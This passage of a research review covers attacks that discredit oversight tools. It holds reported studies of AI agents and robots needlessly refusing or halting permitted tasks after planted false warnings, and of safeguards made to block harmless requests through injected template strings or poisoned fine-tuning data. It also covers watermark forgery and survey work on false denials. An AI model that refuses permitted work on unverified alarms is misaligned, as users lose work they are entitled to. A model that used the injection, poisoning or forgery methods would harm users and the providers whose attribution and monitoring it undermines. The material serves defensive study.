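With a threshold of about 0.9, the check raised FGWS's accuracy on RedHerring news stories from 34.9 to 82.6 percent. It also lowered the detection of ordinary PWWS attacks from 96.8 to 88.9 percent, so the detector missed more than three times as many of them. Because all of those PWWS texts had fooled the classifier, the platform would have labelled each additional missed text wrongly without warning anyone.

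Suppose a platform receives 1,000 RedHerring texts and 1,000 PWWS texts like those in the experiment. The check would prevent 477 false alarms and add 79 misses, or about one miss for every six false alarms prevented. It would be worth using if a miss is less than six times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as bad, as in the agent-monitor example, the platform would be better off accepting the false alarms, provided it had enough moderators to review them. The check seems more worthwhile if RedHerring texts greatly outnumber ordinary attacks.

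An institution that adopts the check agrees to ignore a whole class of its detector's alarms, which is one way a discrediting attack succeeds. The adversary in Rusert's spam example wanted altered spam to get through, and with the check in place, somewhat more of it does. An attacker who knows about the check could also try to write messages that make the classifier confidently wrong, so that the check cancels the alarm. Rusert didn't test this kind of adaptation.

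The check would also have failed to correct the false alarm in two of Rusert's five published examples of RedHerring texts, because the classifier's confidence was below 0.9.

Retraining helped even less. Rusert retrained WDR on RedHerring texts and attacked it again on 500 new Rotten Tomatoes reviews. With one classifier, retraining raised the detector's accuracy under attack from 11.0 to 16.4 percent. With two other classifiers, accuracy rose by between 8 and 9 points, but the detector was still wrong on nearly nine texts in ten.

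### Safeguards that block harmless requests

Most research on language model safeguards is about jailbreaks, in which someone gets a harmful request past the safeguard. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, instead made safeguards block harmless requests. Their main targets were the Llama Guard models, which label conversations with a language model as safe or unsafe.

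The attacker in this study has to insert a short string of text into the victim's prompt template, the standard text that many programs wrap around a user's request before sending it to the model. The attacker could do this, for example, by exploiting a software flaw or tricking the user into installing a bad template. An automatic search shortens the string and makes it look less like a harmful request, while checking that it still triggers the safeguard.

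When the attacker could inspect the safeguard's internal workings, strings of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3 block more than 97 percent of harmless requests. The strings worked better at the end of a request (99 percent) than at a random position (84 percent), and they worked best on short requests. Llama Guard 3 was more vulnerable than the first Llama Guard, especially to strings at random positions, which made the first version block only 54 percent of harmless requests. A new version of a safeguard can apparently become more vulnerable to these attacks if its developers mainly test for jailbreaks.

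Attackers who could only send requests and read the answers did less well. They still got Llama Guard 3 to block about 85 percent of requests, but the rate was at most 53 percent on GPT-3.5 and under 16 percent on GPT-4o, two of OpenAI's older models. Strings developed on Llama Guard 3 worked on GPT-4o only 0.7 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger reasoning protects a model against strings that make little sense, but they didn't test this.

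The researchers also tried poisoning the data used to fine-tune a model by pairing harmless requests with refusals. This attack requires access to the training process but very few examples. With 20 examples and a trigger phrase that later appears in the user's template, GPT-3.5 refused 78 percent of harmless requests and GPT-4o refused 12.5 percent. The trigger was an ordinary polite instruction that few people would notice.

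Safety training can cause a milder version of this effect without any attacker. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces some unnecessary refusals to harmless phrases that appear inside harmful training examples. As the model learns to refuse those examples, it also comes to associate the harmless phrases with refusal, much as SpamBayes came to associate "meeting" with spam. An operator who sees a sudden rise in refusals therefore can't assume that someone provoked them. The paper proposes training the model to answer harmless requests that contain those phrases.

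Zhang and colleagues tested two existing jailbreak defences against their own attack. One makes random changes to the request, and the other adds text optimised to resist manipulation. Both reduced the number of harmless requests that the attack caused the safeguard to block. But with either defence, the safeguard caught fewer than 30 percent of unsafe requests and blocked more than 10 percent of safe ones even without an attack.

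A user under this attack would see one harmless request after another refused and have good reason to think the safeguard is broken. The company that runs the safeguard would see the full request, including the strange string, but its overall refusal rate may hardly change because the attack affects only users with altered templates. The attack is thus better suited to producing angry customers and embarrassing screenshots than to misleading the company's engineers. Zhang and colleagues presented it as a denial-of-service attack and did not study how either group would react. They advised users who notice many failed requests to inspect the whole chain by hand, which would probably expose the string.

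### False warnings to agents

An AI agent, which uses tools to carry out tasks, may check its own actions by stopping when it finds a sign of danger. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, tested whether an outsider could exploit this. The attacker plants a false warning in a document the agent will read, claiming that the item it is handling is on hold and that nobody may publish or send it. The official records still show the item as approved, so the agent should finish the job, after checking if necessary.

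Xiao used 51 tasks from the AgentAbstain benchmark and counted how often agents completed the ordinary version of a task but failed when the document contained a false warning. With the benchmark's original instructions, DeepSeek's V4 Pro failed on 22 percent of the tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 27 percent and Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 10 percent. When Xiao added an instruction to put caution first and stop at any sign of risk, the failure rates rose to 65, 41 and 86 percent, respectively.

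Gemini's result matters most for anyone choosing safety instructions. Without a false warning, it completed 96 percent of the tasks whether or not it had the cautious instruction. A company that tested the instruction only on ordinary tasks would conclude that the extra caution cost nothing. Once somebody planted false warnings, the same instruction would bring most of the work to a halt, and the company would be tempted to delete it. (GPT-5.4's figures are harder to interpret, because the cautious instruction also reduced its success on ordinary tasks from 88 to 71 percent.)

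Xiao's defence labels each record with its source and how far to trust it. The agent also follows a rule called Verify-Before-Abstain. If a warning comes only from an untrusted source, the agent looks for confirmation in the official records or the document's contents, and stops only if it finds some. Xiao tested this on 15 document-analysis tasks and 16 publishing tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed despite a false warning.

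| Agent and type of task | Original instructions | Caution first | Source labels and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, document analysis | 80 | 27 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4, document analysis | 67 | 33 | 73 |
| Gemini, document analysis | 100 | 13 | 100 |
| DeepSeek, publishing | 69 | 19 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4, publishing | 50 | 31 | 38 |
| Gemini, publishing | 81 | 38 | 75 |

In document analysis, the defence undid most of the damage from the cautious instruction, but on publishing tasks GPT-5.4 and Gemini still did worse than with their original instructions. With so few tasks and usually one attempt at each, a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance.

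An attacker might forge the labels. When Xiao marked a false warning as official but left the real records unchanged, the agents in document analysis stopped on 0, 20 and 7 percent of the tasks, much as they had with accurate labels. Some of them had checked the records instead of relying on the label. On publishing tasks, however, the forged label raised Gemini's stopping rate from 25 to 38 percent.

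When the attacker could also alter the official records, the agents stopped on 93 to 100 percent of the document-analysis tasks. Stopping was then the right response, because every source the agent could consult confirmed the hold. The defence therefore works only if the attacker cannot alter the records. It also assumes that every source is labelled correctly. Xiao supplied the labels in these experiments and did not show how a company could authenticate them.

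Agents that have learned to discount warnings might also ignore real ones. To check this, Xiao gave them documents containing mock confidential data and a true warning from an untrusted source. In seven publishing tasks, the defence reduced Gemini's leaks from four to one and DeepSeek's from three to two, but GPT-5.4's rose from two to three. In document analysis, DeepSeek leaked nothing with its original instructions but leaked once with the defence. These numbers are too small to show whether the defence makes leaks more or less likely.

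The wording of a warning can matter more than its content. In seven document-analysis tasks, a document was under a legal hold, so the agent should have stopped. DeepSeek stopped every time when an emphatic notice prohibited any use, and never when the document described the hold in neutral, factual language. The difference disappeared on publishing tasks. If the pattern holds in some settings, agents there will obey false alarms that sound urgent and overlook real dangers that are described neutrally.

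### False warnings to robots

Robots that listen for spoken warnings have the same weakness. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) simulated household robots run by four AI models and added short false warnings to the transcript of what the robots heard. The five most effective warnings stopped undefended robots in an average of 68 percent of trials. Different warnings in succession worked better than one warning repeated, apparently because the models treated them as independent evidence of the same emergency. Claims that the robot's camera couldn't check, such as an overheating motor, worked better than visible hazards such as a spill on the floor.

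An instruction to treat everything the robot heard as unreliable reduced the stops to 12 percent on average, but with it all four models responded to fewer than 7 percent of genuine spoken hazards. One model, Qwen, rarely stopped outright but kept acknowledging the false warnings instead of continuing its task. It also stalled often when nobody was attacking. Steinberg and Gal tested seven sets of instructions and found none that let the models reliably distinguish false warnings from real ones. They recommend checks outside the language model, such as verifying who is speaking before the model receives the words, but they didn't test any.

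Sometimes a robot responded to a false warning by alerting a human. Steinberg and Gal write that operators who receive many such alerts learn to ignore them. Rosenthal and colleagues' Nuisance adversary aims for this "cry wolf" effect, but the simulation included no operators, so it provides no evidence of the effect.

### What happens after the false alarm

None of these researchers observed an operator dropping or weakening a tool. Rusert's three annotators came closest to being operators, but they could not switch the detector off. The other researchers either assumed that people would give up on the tools or did not address the question.

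It is hard to guess from the rate of false alarms whether moderators would stop trusting a detector. The volunteers in the intrusion-alarm experiment didn't pass on fewer real alarms when more of their alarms were false. RedHerring made some detectors flag more than nine in ten texts that contained no attack on the classifier. But moderators would see those texts mixed in with others, and might see them for months rather than the hour the volunteers spent.

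*Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-Assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies how an attacker could reduce people's trust in an AI adviser and their reliance on it. Lu and colleagues argue that research on attacks mostly measures harm to the model's performance and pays little attention to the people who use it. They ran an experiment with human subjects on the timing of attacks and designed a method for deciding when to attack. In their evaluations, attackers who used the method achieved more than those who used simpler strategies. This is closer to a discrediting attack than the RedHerring experiments are, because the attacks were meant to reduce trust and the researchers measured that reduction. However, an adviser that helps one person make decisions differs from a monitor that a company has installed to catch misconduct, partly because a person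 can stop taking advice without a manager's approval.

In *Position*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) argue in general terms, without reporting observed attacks, that adversaries can exploit the way people's trust changes as they work with an AI system. They say security researchers should study adversaries and these changes in trust together.

To fill the gap, an experiment could have working moderators run an attack detector for several weeks, with RedHerring texts mixed into one group's queue but not another's. The moderators could raise the threshold, ignore some kinds of alarm or ask their manager to remove the detector, and the researchers would record what they did. A third group would get the same texts after a warning that somebody might be provoking false alarms. If that group kept the detector and the unwarned group dropped it, a short warning might protect a tool better than the confidence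 check, without letting through more attacks.

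## Laboratory forgery of AI watermarks

An adversary can also cause false alarms in a watermark detector through forgery, which means putting a valid-looking watermark on content that should not carry it. The detector finds the mark and attributes the content to a company whose AI never produced it.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To add a common kind of watermark, the provider uses a secret key to choose a set of favoured tokens, which the model then picks more often than it otherwise would. In most versions, this set changes with the preceding tokens.

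Anthropic marks the output of its model Claude in broadly this way to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic explains how Claude's new text watermark works, flags its limitations*. In an example from iClarified's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's AI Text, Here's How It Works* (2026), the watermark might lead Claude to describe the weather as "overcast" instead of "grey".

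To check a text, someone with the key sorts the vocabulary again at each position and counts the favoured words. Suppose the key favours half the vocabulary and the text is 200 words long. An unmarked text should contain about 100 favoured words, or 50 percent. This one contains 130, or 65 percent. The standard test, as *An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) sets it out, is

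*z* = (*G* − *γ* × *T*) / √(*T* × *γ* × (1 − *γ*)),

where *G* is the number of favoured words in the text, *T* its length and *γ* the share of the vocabulary that the key favours. Here

*z* = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30 / 7.07 = 4.24,

so the count is 4.24 standard deviations above what chance would produce. On a normal curve, about one unmarked text in 90,000 would score that high. A detector that flags every text scoring 4.24 or more therefore has a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 90,000.

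The normal curve is only an approximation, and an exact calculation for this example gives about 1 in 75,000. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) also found that the z-test's actual false-alarm rate was consistently higher than the theoretical one. The length of the text matters even more. A 20-word text with the same 65 percent of favoured words is hardly evidence of a watermark, because about one in eight unmarked texts of that length would have at least as many.

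The base-rate problem that Axelsson described for intrusion alarms also affects watermark detectors, even when no one forges a watermark. In *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) imagine a platform that checks a million documents, one in a thousand of them watermarked. If the detector catches 90 percent of the watermarked documents and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others, only 47.4 percent of its flags are correct.

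### Forgery and removal

Most work on attacking watermarks concerns removal, a form of subversion in which someone edits AI content until the detector no longer finds the mark. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, call resistance to removal "robustness" and resistance to forgery "security". They warn that a robust mark is unreliable if attackers can copy it onto other content.

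A forger might write something hateful with an unrestricted model and add another company's watermark so that that company gets the blame. A forger might also watermark a genuine photograph to make it look synthetic. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reject and Report* that this amplifies the liar's dividend, because the person in the photograph can cite a detector when calling it fake.

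Both of these forgers need the public to believe the detector, whereas a forger who wants to discredit it has to reveal that the mark was forged. The same forged image can first embarrass the company and then discredit the detector when the forgery is revealed. After that, people who did make harmful images with the company's model can claim that somebody planted the mark.

Anyone who sees only the detector's result can't tell a forged watermark from an ordinary mistake. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported in October that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google then updated the detector.

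### Choosing keys at random

Many forgers collect a large number of watermarked texts and learn to imitate their statistical pattern. Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025) designed a defence against them in *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*. Their threat model explicitly includes damage to the detector's reputation, describing users who falsely accuse a provider, "eroding trust in the attribution system".

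The provider holds several secret keys and picks one at random for each answer. The detector tests a text against all of them:

- If it finds no key's mark, the text did not come from the provider.
- If it finds exactly one, the text is genuine.
- If it finds two or more, somebody has probably forged the mark.

A forger who learns from a mixed collection of answers tends to imitate several marks at once and so gives the forgery away. Suppose there are *r* keys, and a forged text triggers each one independently with the same probability *p*. The chance that it triggers exactly one is

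*r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*r* − 1),

which is highest when *p* = 1/*r*. With four keys, the maximum is 0.42. A strong imitation does much worse: if *p* is 0.8, the forgery passes less than 3 percent of the time. The maximum does not depend on how many marked texts the forger has collected, which is the main attraction of the scheme.

A 42 percent maximum is still a weak guarantee, and adding keys barely lowers it. Even with an unlimited number of keys, it stays above 36 percent. The defence did better in the experiments because the forgers triggered too many keys.

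The table shows one of those experiments, in which the forger learned from marked answers and then tried to produce harmful text that the detector would accept as genuine. The middle column gives the results when the provider uses random keys but accepts a text with any number of marks.

| Number of keys | Theoretical maximum (%) | Success if any key is enough (%) | Success if exactly one key must match (%) |
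|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 75 | 75 |
| 2 | 50 | 68 | 50 |
| 3 | 44 | 61 | 35 |
| 4 | 42 | 51 | 21 |
| 6 | 40 | 39 | 14 |
| 8 | 39 | 35 | 12 |

Using four keys instead of one reduced the rate of this type of forgery from 64–87 percent to 15–26 percent across four kinds of text watermark and two sets of harmful requests. When forgers fine-tuned their own model on the marked texts, the rate fell from 82 to 6 percent on one set of requests and from 74 to 1 percent on the other. With four keys, the detector also missed about 3 percent of genuine marked texts, up from none with one key.

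These results depend on the forger being unable to tell which key marked which text. When Aremu and colleagues told the forger which key marked each text in a training sample, forgeries succeeded up to 65 percent of the time against four keys. Forgers who had to sort the texts themselves reached 62 percent against a watermark that always favours the same words, and 45 percent against one whose favoured words change with the context. The defence also does not stop someone from changing a few words in a genuine answer to reverse its meaning, because the original mark survives.

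The detector also had a high false-alarm rate. Aremu and colleagues set it so that 1 percent of unmarked texts would trigger at least one key. On Phan and colleagues' imaginary platform, that rate would produce nearly 10,000 false alarms and only about 970 correct flags. A provider could choose a stricter cutoff, but the detector would miss more genuine marked texts.

The verdict of "two or more" keys may be the most useful part for an institution worried about its reputation, because it lets the provider log forgery attempts. With a single key, a failed forgery looks like any unmarked text, so the provider learns nothing from it. If half of a forger's texts trigger more than one key and the provider checks ten of them, the chance that at least one exposes the campaign is 99.9 percent.

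But an honest user who pastes together parts of several answers can also trigger two keys. Aremu and colleagues therefore recommend that the detector flag such text for review instead of reporting a forgery. An adversary could deliberately do the same pasting to flood the reviewers with false reports of forgery, much as the Nuisance adversary floods administrators with intrusion alarms.

### Tying the mark to the picture

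Several image watermarks can be copied from a single image, so random keys can't protect them from forgery. The image generators involved start from random noise and refine it into a picture. In the watermarks that Wang and colleagues studied, a secret key determines which numbers in the noise are positive and which are negative. To check an image, the detector runs the generation process backwards to estimate the noise. A forger with a similar generator can do the same, then transfer the noise, including the watermark, to another picture.

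Wang and colleagues' scheme, Tripwire-WM, puts a second message in the noise. The watermark uses only the signs of the numbers, so their sizes are free to carry a description of the image. The generator works in four steps:

1. It makes a draft image from the marked noise.
2. A secret neural network condenses what the draft shows into 128 bits.
3. The system encrypts this summary and writes it into the sizes of the numbers.
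4. The generator makes the final image from the altered noise.

The detector reads the summary from the noise and compares it with a fresh summary of the image. If a forger has moved the watermark from a picture of a harbour to a picture of a riot, the summary in the noise still describes the harbour. The detector then reports a forgery, and it can also identify for the owner which original image the forger used. If heavy editing has made the summary unreadable, the detector normally returns "unverified", which rejects the image without labelling it a forgery.

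The table gives results for forgers who had the owner's image generator, which is the hardest case. Each range covers two underlying watermarks. SemBind, an earlier defence, also ties the mark to the image's content, but it rejects forgeries without reporting them.

| Forgery | Accepted with no defence (%) | Accepted by SemBind (%) | Accepted by Tripwire-WM (%) | Reported by Tripwire-WM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
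| New picture, source made from an everyday caption | 96–97 | 17–46 | 1–2 | 94 |
| New picture, source made from an image-generator prompt | 92–95 | 38–61 | 11–13 | 78–82 |
| Mark moved to a real photograph | 99–100 | 9–55 | 0 | 100 |

The last row matters most for the liar's dividend, but each result in it comes from only 100 forgeries. Finding no accepted forgeries in a sample that small is consistent with a true acceptance rate of 2 or 3 percent.

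Tripwire-WM wrongly reported between 0.3 and 1.0 percent of genuine, unedited images as forgeries, and at most 1.0 percent after blurring, compression or similar editing. For unmarked images, its design should keep false reports of forgery to about one in a million. One rival detector raised an alert on more than 95 percent of genuine images after blurring, so anyone with a photo editor could have filled its owner's log with false reports.

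A 1 percent false alarm rate is still a problem when forgeries are rare. Suppose an owner checks a million genuine marked images and 100 forgeries. At the highest rates in these tests, Tripwire-WM would flag all 100 forgeries and 10,000 genuine images as forged, so just under 1 percent of the flagged images would be forgeries. The owner could investigate the flagged images but would be unwise to publish them as accusations.

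The scheme also depends on keeping the key and the summarising network secret and on preventing the forger from submitting images to the detector. When Wang and colleagues gave the forger the network, the detector accepted up to 82.6 percent of forgeries. An extra check reduced that to zero, but they didn't test it against forgers who were prepared for it.

Even if its secrets have not leaked, Tripwire-WM distinguishes pictures only roughly. Its summary of a picture distinguishes a dog from a cat but not one dog from another. A forgery that shows a different person in the same scene would pass, which is a serious gap for political images.

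### SynthID-Image's threat model

Google has used SynthID-Image to watermark more than ten billion images and video frames. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) treat forgery and removal as an attacker's two main objectives. The forger in their threat model wants to attribute a potentially incriminating image to the wrong source. Their threat model does not list discrediting the detector as an objective, although a forger could use the same tools to do so.

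SynthID-Image adds its mark after the generator has finished the image. Gowal and colleagues trained it to make each mark depend on the image, so that a mark taken from one image is unlikely to work on another. They also suggest keeping a compact fingerprint of every generated image in a database. An image would pass only if it had both the right mark and a matching fingerprint. A forger who marked a genuine photograph would fail, because Google would have no record of generating it. But fingerprints cost money to store, and chance matches become more common as the database grows, so a provider might have to delete old ones.

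Gowal and colleagues say perfect security is impossible, and that they aim to make attacks by outsiders too expensive at scale. Their main experiments test image quality and whether the watermark survives 30 kinds of editing. An external version of SynthID detected 99.98 percent of marked images after such editing, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. The researchers give no comparable figure for forgery, so outsiders can't tell from these results how often a forged mark would pass.

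A company can't change the watermarks on images that people have already downloaded, even if it updates its detector. If a forger learns to copy one version of the mark, the company must either accept some forgeries or reject genuine images that carry the same version.

Access to the detector has also changed since Gowal and colleagues wrote. In 2025, only trusted testers could use the verification service. Google released its detector to the public on 7 October 2026 (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*), and iClarified reports that Anthropic plans to let outside software query its text detector. Aremu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both assume that the forger has no access to the detector. With a public detector, a forger can test versions until one passes and publish only that one. Query limits would slow this down.

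Keeping the detector private creates a problem that Phan and colleagues call a "trust bottleneck", because outside auditors have to take the provider's word for the result. If a company were accused of producing a hateful image and replied that the mark was forged, it would be asking the public to trust its own private test.

### Hard to remove, easy to copy

A watermark has to survive ordinary edits, such as cropping or compressing an image. But a watermark that survives these edits may also survive edits that turn the content into something else. *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (2026) reports this trade-off in two existing image watermarks. Stable Signature resisted forgery but was easy to remove, while Gaussian Shading resisted removal but was easy to forge.

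The trade-off does not always hold, because some watermarks are easy both to forge and to remove. Aremu and colleagues tested one text watermark that could be forged about three-quarters of the time when it used a single key, and a strong paraphrasing program removed it from about 90 percent of texts. Adding keys made the watermark harder to forge but no harder to remove.

Newer schemes are designed to resist both removal and forgery. After ordinary editing and attempts at removal, Tripwire-WM's acceptance rate for genuine images was at most 3.1 percentage points below that of the underlying watermark alone. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (Zhu, Wang and Gao, 2026) describes a scheme that uses the meaning of the user's prompt to vary both the mark and when the generator inserts it, and also reports better resistance to both attacks. All these results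 come from the schemes' own designers, and independent attackers often find weaknesses that designers missed.

When a provider must choose between making a watermark hard to remove and making it hard to forge, resistance to forgery seems more important for the detector's reputation. Finding a mark that is hard to copy is strong evidence that the content came from the provider, even if the mark is easy to remove. Its absence proves little, but the provider can explain that limit in advance. If the mark is easy to copy, every positive result can be disputed, however hard the mark is to remove, and positive results are the ones that lead to accusations.

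### From a forged mark to lost trust

These experiments test only the first step of a discrediting attack. They show that an adversary can cause a false attribution and how often attempts succeed. No journalist, moderator or member of the public saw the detectors' results, so the experiments couldn't measure whether anyone's trust changed.

A low forgery rate may protect trust less than it seems to. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of passing, a forger who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and one convincing image might be enough for a news story. But reporters who learned that the other 99 attempts failed might conclude that the detector had done well.

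People's reactions to the defences are also uncertain. A verdict of "forged" could reassure users that the detector catches forgeries, or it could make them think forgery is common. Users might take "unverified" to mean "fake". Wang and colleagues send their reports to the model's owner, who could keep them private. But if reports of thousands of forgery attempts leaked, the owner would look worse for having hidden them.

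Many people will never run a watermark detector and will hear only that someone has broken a watermark, as they did with the April 2026 claim about SynthID. Their trust may depend more on who makes the claim and how the company responds than on whether the forgery rate is 1 percent or 20 percent.

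## Experiments on false claims and on what counters them

Most people can't check whether a watermark or a monitor is broken, so they have to decide whom to believe. Political scientists have studied a similar choice that people face when a politician caught in a scandal says the evidence is fake. Unlike the laboratory attacks on software, their experiments measure whether a false claim changes people's minds. But most of these experiments test claims about a single piece of evidence, whereas a discrediting attack targets the tool that produced it.

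### The liar's dividend

In *Deep Fakes*, the legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) describe the liar's dividend, the advantage that deepfakes give someone accused on the strength of a genuine recording. Deepfakes are recordings that AI has made or altered so that people seem to say or do things they never did. The accused person can produce a doctored recording that contradicts the accusation, but this is risky because an expert may expose it. They can also call the genuine recording a deepfake, which requires no technical skill, only an audience that knows convincing fakes exist.

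Chesney and Citron concluded that the liar's dividend grows as the public learns more about deepfakes. If the same is true of oversight tools, an operator who warns people about forged watermarks also makes it easier to dismiss genuine ones.

Chesney and Citron also described two attacks on institutions. In the first, somebody could provoke an error by tricking a newsroom into reporting a deepfake as real, after which its editors might hesitate to publish genuine recordings. The second targets an intelligence agency. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 showed that public alarm about what an agency can do can create heavy pressure to limit it. Chesney and Citron thought a rival state might use deepfakes to create such alarm on purpose, so that a faked flaw would weaken the agency, though they acknowledged that this would not be easy.

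### Five experiments on false denials

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five online survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Most participants read about the scandal, but in two experiments some watched a video. The researchers then showed participants a response that they had written and attributed to the politician. In four experiments, a control group saw no response.

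Two of the responses falsely called the story misinformation. Each was based on a different theory of why such a claim might work:

- **Informational uncertainty:** The politician suggests that it is hard to know what is true these days. People who want to be accurate become less sure of the story and judge the politician less harshly.
- **Oppositional rallying:** The politician blames opponents for the story. This gives supporters a reason to stay loyal.

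Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each false claim raised their combined score compared with silence.

| How people learned of the scandal | Experiment | Claim stressing uncertainty | Claim blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Text | November 2022 (repeat) | 0.24 | 0.21 |
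| Text | Four experiments combined | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Video | February 2021 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Video | November 2022 (repeat) | No significant effect | 0.14 |

Political psychologists usually call an effect of 0.1 small and 0.2 medium. In the first experiment, 44 percent of the people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. Among those who also read a false claim of misinformation, 32 to 34 percent said this.

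Stressing uncertainty and blaming opponents both worked on a wide range of people, although Schiff and colleagues expected the first to work best on independents and the second to work best on the politician's own party. Blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and by 0.17 in the other party, so party loyalty can't be the whole explanation.

The third experiment compared a false claim of misinformation with an apology and with a plain denial. The false claim produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology, but only 0.06 more than the plain denial, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lying about a scandal increased support in these experiments, but they don't show that falsely claiming misinformation works better than a plain denial.

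It is also unclear how many people believed the lie. In three of the four experiments that used silence as the comparison, the false claims had no significant effect on belief in the scandal. In the last experiment, the researchers asked more clearly whether the politician "really said" the words. In the control group, 44 percent believed the politician had, compared with 36 percent of those who read the claim stressing uncertainty and 35 percent of those who read the one blaming opponents. The researchers advise caution because the results depend so much on how the question is worded.

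*Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”* reports that, in the second experiment, people who believed the politician's claim that the story was false were no less likely to believe the story. Some may have misunderstood the questions or answered them to express an attitude. Either way, a false claim can apparently improve someone's reputation without clearly changing what people think happened. Similarly, a false claim that an oversight tool is flawed might reduce support for the tool among people who never decided whether the flaw was real.

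### Denying what people can see

Schiff and colleagues had predicted that false claims would work less well against video than against text, because people think video is harder to fake. They did not expect most of the claims to fail to raise support at all. They suggested several reasons why blaming opponents worked against video in 2022 but not in 2021. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22 to 8 percent. The 2022 experiment also took place just after an election, when partisan feeling may have been stronger, and it recruited participants through a different company.

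Part of the gap between text and video may come from how the denials were worded. Politicians facing a written report said only that the story was untrue, while those facing a video said it was a deepfake, which implies that somebody made the effort to fake it.

In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found that people rated a politician's leadership ability higher after a false claim that a damaging video was a deepfake than after an apology. In an online German-language study, they showed 182 people a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, and told them that the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology for one politician, and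 4.07 and 3.01 for the other.

These differences are large, but much of the gap may come from the harm done by apologising, because an apology for being drunk at work confirms the accusation. The experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent. Schiff and colleagues did compare false claims with silence and found that most false claims against video brought no benefit, so the two results are compatible.

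The deepfake claim also made participants more suspicious of the clip. On a scale from 1 ("not technically manipulated") through 4 ("undecided") to 7 ("technically manipulated"), the average for one politician was 5.21 after the deepfake claim and 4.09 after the apology. For the other, it was 4.12 and 3.32. But these doubts accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings. The participants were mostly students, judging foreign politicians they couldn't vote for.

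Grohmann and colleagues suggest another reason for the contrast with the American experiments. Participants there found half of the videos somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe what they have come across before. If so, a politician has the best chance of discrediting a recording when it is new.

### Does awareness help the liar?

Chesney and Citron's prediction that public education increases the dividend has some support. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* summarizes the American experiments and suggests that false deepfake claims may become more effective as awareness of deepfakes grows. That suggestion rests mainly on the one positive result for video in 2022, which has other possible explanations, as already mentioned.

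According to the supporting material, people who said a false claim had increased their support were more worried about fake news than other participants, and more confident that they could spot it. But among people from the opposing party, blaming opponents worked better on those who knew less about deepfakes. These comparisons between participants don't show what would happen if the public learned more about deepfakes.

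Democratic Erosion's *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation* (2024) reviews tests of nine ways to counter false claims about US elections. It concludes that corrections generally work, whether given before or after a false claim, and that they do not make people distrust true information. This suggests that an operator can explain a tool's limits without making people stop believing its results, at least if the explanation also corrects a false claim.

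### From the evidence to the tool

A politician who calls a video fake denies one piece of evidence, while someone making a discrediting attack denies the reliability of the instrument that produces the evidence, such as a detector that people use on thousands of videos. In the experiments on politicians, the nearest equivalent to such an instrument is the news media, and both research teams asked participants how much they trusted it.

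Schiff and colleagues found no significant effect on trust in the media in the four experiments that compared a false claim with silence, and Grohmann and colleagues found no effect either. A company that dismisses one audit finding as false might therefore protect its reputation without reducing trust in audits. But these experiments tested a single claim, and only 23 to 33 percent of the American control groups trusted the media. A respected auditor has more trust to lose, and a long campaign might reduce trust even if a single statement doesn't.

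Trust in the media was, however, 0.12 standard deviations lower after a false claim of misinformation than after an apology. Schiff and colleagues suggest that the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the media had reported the scandal correctly. Similarly, a company that admits an oversight tool's warning was right could give outsiders a reason to trust the tool's next warning.

The difference between text and video probably matters for oversight tools too. A detector usually gives a score or a verdict, which people have to take on trust, as they do a written report of what a politician said. A tool that also preserves the suspicious action for reviewers to examine should be harder to discredit with a bare denial.

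Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, used fake fact-checks to test something closer to an attack on oversight. They showed 788 Dutch adults a genuine video in which Frans Timmermans promoted the European Union's climate plans. Some participants then read a fake fact-check, which said either that the video contained inaccurate claims or that it was a deepfake made by the climate lobby.

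Both versions of the fact-check made the genuine video less credible. In an earlier pilot with 108 people, the video's average rating was 4.37 out of 7 without a fact-check and about 3.8 with either version. Participants in the main experiment found the deepfake accusation harder to believe than the accusation of inaccuracy, but it reduced the video's credibility about as much, so people can apparently doubt an accusation and still lower their opinion of its target.

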